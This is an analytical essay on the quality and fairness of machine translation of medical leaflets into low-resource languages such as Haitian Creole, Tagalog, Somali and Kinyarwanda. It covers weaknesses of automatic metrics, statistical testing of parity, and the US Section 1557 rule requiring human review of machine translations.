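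COMET scores dropped only slightly for the worst translations. COMET gave 73.3 out of 100 to the GPT-5 translation that the experts marked at zero. Across the recipe book, the two worst passages averaged more than 55 points below the others in the experts' marks but only 4.8 points below them on COMET. BLEU gave only 9.1 to a GPT-5 translation that the experts marked at 95.7, because its wording differed from the reference.

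BLEU scores can also be fairly high on medical text that people find unsafe. Google Translate scored 47.82 on Nigatu and colleagues' Amharic sentences from the World Health Organization. In the parity study, only Spanish and Vietnamese scored higher against professional translations. But when native speakers judged a set of Amharic and Tigrinya sentences that included these, they found 38.5% inadequate. BLEU isn't comparable across languages, so the figures don't rank Google Translate against newer models, but they show that a system can score near 50 and still produce many faulty sentences.

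Da Silva and Eicher's study of religious articles in 18 languages found a much lower correlation, but it is weaker evidence about translation. Token-F1, their word-overlap score, had a rank correlation of 0.232 with human ratings of adequacy and 0.285 with the share of expected facts that an answer contained. The raters judged answers in English, not translations, and agreed so little that no score could have correlated strongly with their ratings. The low correlation is a reason to distrust small differences in that study, including those that suggest a gap, but we can infer little from it about LaBSE or COMET.

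Human marking can also be unreliable. In 224 of 1,543 judgements (14.5%), the same raters gave an answer the top mark for adequacy while recording on a checklist that it lacked at least one expected fact. The overall marks in these cases were evidently too generous.

### Counting serious errors

A better test would have graders fluent in Creole or Tagalog read the translations, without knowing which came from a machine, and record each error and its severity. Nigatu and colleagues used five levels of clinical risk, from insignificant to life-threatening. Such a scale separates a clumsy phrase from an Amharic prescription that gives a dose of 500 mg but omits the drug's name, amoxicillin.

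Evaluators have to report the number of serious errors separately, because even a severity-weighted average can hide them. Under Zainaldin and colleagues' penalties, a 1,000-word leaflet with one reversed warning and no other errors would score 97.5 out of 100, above the 95 they required for their highest grade.

To deal with this, they added a stricter rule under which a single critical error fails the whole passage. Without the three hardest passages, the recipe translations averaged 93.1, only about 2 points below those of the explanatory work. Under the stricter rule, 61.9% of them passed, compared with 86.7% for the explanatory work. The recipe translations were therefore noticeably less safe to read, despite the similar averages.

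Detecting rare errors also requires large samples. Suppose a bilingual nurse read one model's Haitian Creole translations of all 22 documents in the parity study and found no serious error. If 13% of the model's leaflets contained one, a sample of 22 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, she would have to read about 300 leaflets without finding a serious error, and someone would have to do the same in Spanish to compare the two languages.

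Automatic tools could reduce this work if researchers used them to find suspicious passages rather than to certify good ones. *INVAR-Agri* reports that simple rules find wrong numbers and units with high precision, so a program could flag the tenfold overdose in the table above, or the 5 pounds that became 5 kilograms in one of Nigatu and colleagues' examples. Graders could then start with the lowest-scoring of the other passages. They would still need to read a random sample of the passages that passed, since a reversed warning can score as well as a correct one.

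## What parity in one kind of document does and does not establish

Even if the automatic scores are reliable, finding no difference in quality between the Spanish, Haitian Creole and Tagalog translations of the 22 leaflets does not establish that machine translation is fair to patients whatever language they speak. That conclusion also assumes that there is no difference because none was detected, that two languages represent thousands of others, that results on leaflets extend to everything else patients read, write and say, and that patients will understand a text if it is translated well.

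### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that two groups do not differ. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. Researchers usually reject the assumption if the p-value is below 0.05. They learn little from a higher value, because a real difference can also produce one if the study is small or its measurements are noisy.

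A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the new method is worse by at least a fixed margin, whereas an ordinary test starts by assuming no difference. Researchers reject the non-inferiority test's assumption only if the whole 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of losses compatible with the data) lies below the margin. An equivalence test sets a margin in both directions, so the interval must rule out both a large gain and a large loss. Small, noisy studies have wide intervals, so they tend to fail these two tests but find "no significant difference" in an ordinary one.

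The two kinds of test can give conflicting results on the same data, as they did for the Spanish translations in the Seattle hospital study. Martos and colleagues had agreed on their 0.2-point margin with the hospital's language staff. The table shows how far the machine's average mark fell below the professional translators' mark.

| Spanish mark | Machine's loss | 95% interval | Significantly worse? | Shown to be non-inferior? |
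|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.38 | 0.23 to 0.53 | yes | no |
| Meaning | 0.08 | −0.04 to 0.20 | no | no |
| Adequacy | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.19 | no | yes |
| Severity of errors | 0.03 | −0.09 to 0.14 | no | yes |

The professionals averaged 4.54 on meaning and the machine 4.46. The difference is not significant (p = 0.09), but the interval reaches 0.20, so the data do not rule out a loss as large as the margin. The loss on adequacy is the same to two decimal places, but adequacy passes because its interval stops at 0.19. With a margin of 0.15, adequacy would have failed too.

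The reported p-value seems to come from a one-sided test, which counts only chance results unfavourable to the machine. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.06 and a two-sided p-value of about 0.19. The intervals may also be too narrow, since the 148 sections came from only 34 documents and sections of the same document probably pose similar difficulties.

Martos and colleagues call the Spanish machine translations inferior in meaning because they had decided to count any interval that included 0.2 as evidence of inferiority. That goes too far in the other direction. The interval also includes zero and a slight advantage for the machine, so the study is best read as inconclusive. If the researchers had marked four times as many sections and found the same average loss, the interval would have shrunk to roughly 0.02 to 0.14. The machine translations would then have been both significantly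 worse and non-inferior, meaning that the loss was real but small enough to accept.

Anyaegbuna and colleagues did not run a non-inferiority test, but their data might well have passed one. Agreement between models averaged 0.937 for the low-resource languages and 0.945 for the high-resource ones. The published standard deviations give a rough interval of −0.001 to 0.017 for this gap, well below the 0.05 they treat as meaningful.

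However, passing would have shown less than it seems to. The Seattle margin applies to scores that include likely harm to patients, but nobody has shown how a loss of 0.05 on LaBSE affects patients. The rough interval also treats every pair of translations as independent, although the same 22 documents and two low-resource languages recur throughout.

### Two low-resource languages

The main comparison in the parity study (p = 0.066) compared about 175 translations into Haitian Creole and Tagalog with about 350 into Russian, Chinese, Spanish and Vietnamese. That is enough translations to detect fairly small differences between these particular languages. But for a claim about low-resource languages in general, the sample size is the number of languages, which is six, so adding more Creole leaflets would not show whether parity holds for Somali.

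An exact rank test shows how little six languages can reveal. Rank them by score. If resource level makes no difference, the two low-resource languages are equally likely to take any two of the six places, and the number of possible pairs of places is

(6 × 5) / (2 × 1) = 15

The worst result for the low-resource languages is fifth and sixth place, which has a probability of 1/15. A two-sided test also counts the opposite extreme, first and second place. The smallest possible p-value is therefore

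2/15 ≈ 0.133

The test uses only the order of the scores, so Creole and Tagalog could have scored 0.90 or 0.10 without changing the result, as long as the order stayed the same. No gap, however large, could have brought the p-value down to 0.05. In the actual back-translation scores, Creole ranked first and Tagalog fourth, which gives a p-value of 8/15, or 0.53.

| High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Possible placings | Smallest possible p |
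|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 15 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 3 | 35 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 2 | 45 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.029 |

Even with four languages of each kind, a test based only on the order of the scores would find a significant gap only if every low-resource language scored below every high-resource one. If one low-resource language overtook one high-resource one, as Swahili sometimes does, the p-value would rise to 0.057. Tests that also use the size of the scores can reach significance with fewer languages, but they have to assume how scores vary among low-resource languages, and two languages give almost no information about that.

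Testing more languages would help only if researchers chose them for reasons unrelated to how well models handle them. A language could enter the parity study only if a health organisation had repeatedly paid translators to work in it. That usually requires a sizeable community of patients, a usable standard spelling and translators who know the medical vocabulary. The translations also put formal medical text in the language online, where models can learn from it, which probably raises the language's score.

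Few languages are as well served as Haitian Creole, which is in class 2 of the Joshi scheme. Of the scheme's 2,485 languages, 2,413, with about 2 billion speakers, are in the two classes below it. Requiring documents to exist in all eight languages also affects which documents are included. A leaflet about flu or measles is more likely to meet that condition than one about a rare disease, whose vocabulary would be harder for models.

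Martos and colleagues instead chose the four languages that families at the hospital most often needed, including Somali, where the machine did worst. The hospital also tried to improve the system by giving it approved translations of its own documents, 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. It could not do this for Somali, the language that most needed improvement, because the vendor had not enabled the option. Only the Vietnamese system improved, so extra documents might not have helped the Somali translations.

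Results can depend heavily on which languages researchers call low-resource. Han, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice*, had GPT-4o translate 442 medical licensing questions into four languages they class as low-resource, and tested four models on the translations. Accuracy was lower than in Chinese and English by 0.7% in Portuguese, 4.6% in Hindi, 7.2% in Bengali and 10.3% in Arabic. If they had tested only Portuguese, they would have found parity. Da Silva and Eicher used Portuguese as their high-resource comparison.

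### Consent forms, messages and speech

The results from Han and colleagues also suggest that parity on one task may not carry over to another. Arabic had the highest back-translation score of the eight languages in the parity study, but the largest loss on their exam questions. The two studies used different models, and GPT-4o may have introduced errors when it translated the questions, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a patient who reads a good Arabic leaflet and then asks a chatbot about it in Arabic is relying on an ability that the parity study did not test.

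Leaflets also differ from other documents that hospitals hand out, such as consent forms, which patients sign and which have to convey how likely a complication is. In *Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* (2026), Lopez Vera, a public health researcher, warns that machine translation can turn cautious advice into a definite statement or make urgent guidance sound optional. Changing "may affect your fertility" to "will affect your fertility" in a consent form could change a patient's decision.

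Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, suggest having a model tidy a messy doctor's note before translating it. This ought to make the translation easier, but the model could drop a detail while tidying. They advise hospitals to begin with documents and languages that models handle reliably, such as routine Spanish discharge summaries, and to keep human translation for harder cases, like Korean consent forms for surgery.

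Care also depends on translation into English, because patients describe symptoms and ask questions. Lopez Vera cites systematic reviews that found translation in this direction to be substantially less accurate, particularly from non-European languages. In her example, a patient uses an idiom for intermittent tightness in the chest. The machine translates it as "discomfort" instead of "pressure", and the clinician decides that further tests can wait. The English reads well, so nothing alerts the clinician to the error. An interpreter would probably have asked what the patient meant.

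The parity study's back-translations do not establish how well models translate patients' messages into English. Models in the study translated Creole into English hundreds of times, but that Creole was formal prose that a model or a professional had just produced from an English original. A patient's message is written in Creole from the start, in a different style, and has no English original against which anyone could check the translation.

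Dialect also matters more here, since a patient who can read a leaflet in Modern Standard Arabic may still write to the clinic in Moroccan or Egyptian Arabic. Haitian Creole readers may differ in the medical vocabulary they know. The models left 24.3% of the English medical terms in their Creole translations, but only 1.0% of a matching list of French terms. Anyaegbuna and colleagues infer that the models tend to use an English-influenced medical vocabulary. This inference is shaky because their count would miss a French word in Creole spelling, such as *vaksen*. If it is right, the translations may suit a reader in Miami better than one in Port-au-Prince.

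Speech adds another source of error, because software has to recognise the words before a model can translate or answer them. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) used medical questions recorded in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, by 101 community health workers, who provide basic care in villages. The researchers told them to record in a quiet place and check the microphone, and linguists corrected the automatic transcripts before any model answered. The study therefore tests how well models handle Kinyarwanda questions, but not whether they can understand a worker speaking in a crowded clinic.

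### Readers and their alternatives

A faithful translation keeps the faults of its original, so if the English instructions take ten years of schooling to understand, an equally faithful Creole version will probably take about as many. Some groups of readers can therefore understand less than others even when the translations are equally faithful, especially where speakers had less schooling or learned to read in another language. Haitian schools long taught mainly in French, so some people who speak Creole all day may read it slowly.

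According to Slator, the parity study's researchers have similarly said that a linguistically perfect translation can still fail if its vocabulary is too hard for the patient or it misses cultural context. Their study did not test the translations on readers, so it could not detect such failures.

A tool that translates equally well into several languages can still be harder for some speakers to use. For example, a perfect Tagalog leaflet is of little use to a patient who cannot get past an English log-in page. *Designing Beyond Language* (2025), a study of patients with limited English, notes that most AI health tools target people who speak English and are comfortable with technology.

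What a patient would otherwise get matters as much as the quality of the translation. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Martos and colleagues report that a professional translation might take 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances but more often takes several days, by which time most families have gone home. Professional interpreters are also often hard to get in rural areas, primary care and urgent situations, although they are the standard of care, according to *Evaluating LingualAI*, a paper on an app that translates consultations aloud.

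Rutunda and colleagues measured both the gap between languages and the models' gain over the available alternative, Rwandan general practitioners and nurses. Five models and the clinicians answered the health workers' questions, and experts scored a sample of the answers out of 5 on eleven measures, such as whether an answer left out anything important. In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53. In Kinyarwanda, the four models that gave usable answers scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English, but still significantly higher than the clinicians. Gemini's average lead over the general practitioners was 0.83 points across the whole sample.

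A Rwandan health worker who asks in Kinyarwanda gets a slightly worse answer than one who asks in English, but apparently a better answer than a local doctor would have written. Whether this looks like a small shortfall or a large benefit depends on whether fairness is judged by equal quality or by what people would otherwise have.

The average loss of 0.15 points excludes the fifth model, Meditron-70B, which gave unusable answers in Kinyarwanda. If each of those answers had earned the lowest mark of 1, the average loss across all five models would have been about 0.7 points. The 0.15 figure therefore applies only to models that can already use the language. The English and Kinyarwanda scores also appear to come from different questions (416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda, before a few exclusions), so part of the loss could reflect differences between the questions.

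The clinicians' scores may be too low, because the evaluators seemed to prefer long, structured answers and the clinicians wrote short ones. The general practitioners averaged 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but 3.38 for including everything important. A short answer may be more useful to a worker standing beside a patient. Rutunda and colleagues also point out that they tested single questions rather than conversations, and did not measure whether workers follow the advice or whether patients recover.

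Answers of equal quality can differ in price. Companies charge for many models by the token, and answers averaged 1,173 tokens in Kinyarwanda and 905 in English, with a similar number of words. The average answer cost about a quarter more in Kinyarwanda ($0.0044) than in English ($0.0035). A nurse's answer cost $3.80, which Rutunda and colleagues think is probably an overestimate, but it would have to be several hundred times too high for a nurse's answer to be cheaper than a model's.

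Human checking costs far more than the extra tokens. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, using Kinyarwanda would add about $14,000 a year at these prices. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that having people check every answer would cost over $13 million, even at a tenth of what they paid their evaluators, and conclude that this is unsustainable in routine use. American law currently requires something close to this level of checking for medical translation.

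### The American rule on human review

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health-care law of 2010, prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the current rule under it in May 2024. The provision on translation appears as *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A hospital that uses machine translation must have a qualified human translator review the result if any one of three conditions applies:

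- The text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Most medical documents meet at least one condition. A vaccine leaflet probably does, because it tells parents which children should not have the vaccine. The parity finding therefore does not change a hospital's duty, whichever language the hospital translates into.

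In December 2024, the HHS Office for Civil Rights sent hospitals a letter on applying the rule, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024). The office accepted that an emergency may leave no time to review a machine translation beforehand, as when an ambulance worker has no other way to communicate with a patient. A qualified translator must then check the output as soon as practicable. Where the rule does not require review, hospitals should warn patients that the translation may contain errors. The letter is not binding, and the regulation itself contains no emergency exception for machine translation.

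In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS confirmed in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, that the other provisions remain in force. The regulation still contained the review requirement on 20 July 2026.

The law around the review requirement has changed. In December 2025, the National Health Law Program (2025), a legal advocacy group, explained that both Section 1557 and the HHS rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covered unintentional discrimination against people with limited English. This is called disparate impact, where a policy harms one group more even though nobody intended it. A translation tool that works in Spanish and fails in Somali would be a typical case. According to *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*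 (2026), published in October by the health policy research organisation KFF, a separate final rule has now removed the disparate impact test under Title VI. The review requirement probably matters more as a result, because it applies whether or not anyone can prove a disparity.

### Arguments for and against exceptions

Doctors are adopting AI translation tools quickly. Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite an American Medical Association survey in which 57% of physicians already used them or planned to within a year. Lopez and colleagues propose amending Section 1557 to set acceptable error rates, minimum qualifications for a model, and the conditions under which a hospital may use it without human review. For now, they recommend keeping a translator in charge of every final text.

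The strongest reason for exceptions is the number of patients who get nothing. Combining the 8% figure with the share of Seattle documents that contained at least one clinically impactful error gives a rough estimate of what 100 families might receive under two policies.

| Policy and result | Spanish | Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translation only: good translation | 7 | 5 |
| Professional translation only: translation with an impactful error | 1 | 3 |
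| Professional translation only: no translation | 92 | 92 |
| Unreviewed machine translation: good translation | 76 | 3 |
| Unreviewed machine translation: translation with an impactful error | 24 | 97 |

The calculation assumes that the 8% applies equally to both languages. It also relies on a dedicated translation system, and current models probably translate Somali better. For Spanish, dropping review would give ten times as many families a good translation, but 23 more would get a faulty one. For Somali, almost every family would get a faulty translation, and slightly fewer would get a good one than with review. A family with instructions in English knows that it needs help, but a family with wrong instructions in Somali may follow them.

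A rule based on performance would treat the two languages differently, as its supporters want, but it would probably favour the wrong patients first. Spanish speakers would get instant translations while Somali speakers went on waiting for a human. Anyaegbuna and colleagues worry about the shortage of qualified translators, but an exception for languages with few of them would allow unreviewed text in the languages where errors are most likely and the fewest people could spot them.

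Lopez Vera opposes using AI as a routine replacement for interpreters, because patients who do not speak English would then routinely receive a lower standard of care. She accepts that a machine may be better than nothing when no interpreter is available. She also thinks that translating standardised materials may deserve cautious exploration, so she disagrees less with supporters of exceptions about leaflets than about conversations. But she argues that, because patients differ in dialect and health literacy, even translated leaflets cannot be generally assumed to be safe.

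Having a person correct machine drafts is a partial way around the dispute. Across the six languages that Brewster and colleagues tested, this cut the average time per text from 16.8 minutes for translation from scratch to 7.1, and in most of them the quality was as good as a professional translation or better. The saving may do little to shorten delays of several days, since much of that time is presumably spent waiting for a translator to become free. It also disappears when the draft is bad, as in Armenian. Brewster and colleagues suggest that fully automatic translation might be acceptable for low-risk, non-clinical tasks such as scheduling appointments, and only in languages that meet strict standards.

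### Stricter validation and a five-year goal

The February 2026 proposal by Anyaegbuna and co-authors would make non-inferiority in patients' comprehension a condition of use. Slator describes tighter limits where a mistake could kill, as with some medications. For well-documented combinations such as GPT-4o and Spanish, hospitals could skip the initial studies and monitor performance over time. New and high-risk uses, and languages with little digital text, would need an independent study first. A public register, modelled on the one for clinical trials, would prevent developers from publishing only their good results.

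This puts the burden of proof where the evidence is weakest, but it could be a heavy burden. Suppose that 80% of patients understand a professional translation, and that researchers will accept a loss of up to 10 percentage points. For an 80% chance of passing when the two versions are equally clear, a trial needs about this many patients in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 250

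That requires 500 patients for one language and one kind of document, and a margin of 5 points would require about 2,000. A group of hospitals could probably recruit them in Haitian Creole. For a language with a few hundred speakers in a region, the study might never happen, and patients would keep waiting for a translator who may not exist. The register would let small hospitals rely on other people's trials, though results for one model may not hold for its replacement a few months later.

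On 21 September 2026, 60 signatories, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the World Bank and departments of several governments, announced a broader joint goal (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026). Within five years, they want an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are underrepresented in today's models to be able to use AI tools "in their own language and voice." They plan to share open language data and build tests that track progress, but will work out the coalition's structure and governance over the coming year.

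In the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the signatories to the commitment write that AI must work well enough for people "to accomplish what matters to them." That standard is closer to patient comprehension than to a LaBSE score, but they set no threshold for meeting it. If their tests consisted mainly of edited text, a language could meet the goal even though its speakers still could not ask the AI a question aloud in their own dialect.

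A target counted in people can also leave out most languages. By the Joshi figures, 28 languages in class 3 have 1.1 billion speakers, slightly more than all 2,191 languages in class 0. If those 28 count as underrepresented, the coalition could get about a third of the way to its target without helping any of the languages with the least text. The signatories also write that "the barrier is no longer the technology" and ask for data, money and local leadership instead. That fits Kinyarwanda, where models already give useful answers, better than Fon, where models gained almost nothing from reading an article.

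### What the leaflet result can support

Brewster and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT made serious errors in Haitian Creole, but given the parity finding, hospitals should no longer assume that current models do as badly on standard leaflets. They could reasonably have a current model draft a new Creole or Tagalog leaflet for a qualified translator to correct, which the rule already allows. If the automatic scores are a fair guide, this should save a good deal of time, as it did in Arabic. A hospital could check this by timing a few leaflets.

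Anyaegbuna and colleagues also see their results as support for using machine translation in an emergency and checking it afterwards. That is reasonable for an ordinary leaflet that is needed urgently, but less so for a leaflet about a new disease with unfamiliar terms, or for the ambulance worker in the HHS letter, who needs to hold a conversation.

The result also makes the missing comprehension trials worth funding for Creole and Tagalog leaflets, which now look likely enough to pass. In the meantime, the 2024 test results are not a good enough reason for a hospital to use reviewed machine drafts for its Spanish leaflets but refuse them for Creole.
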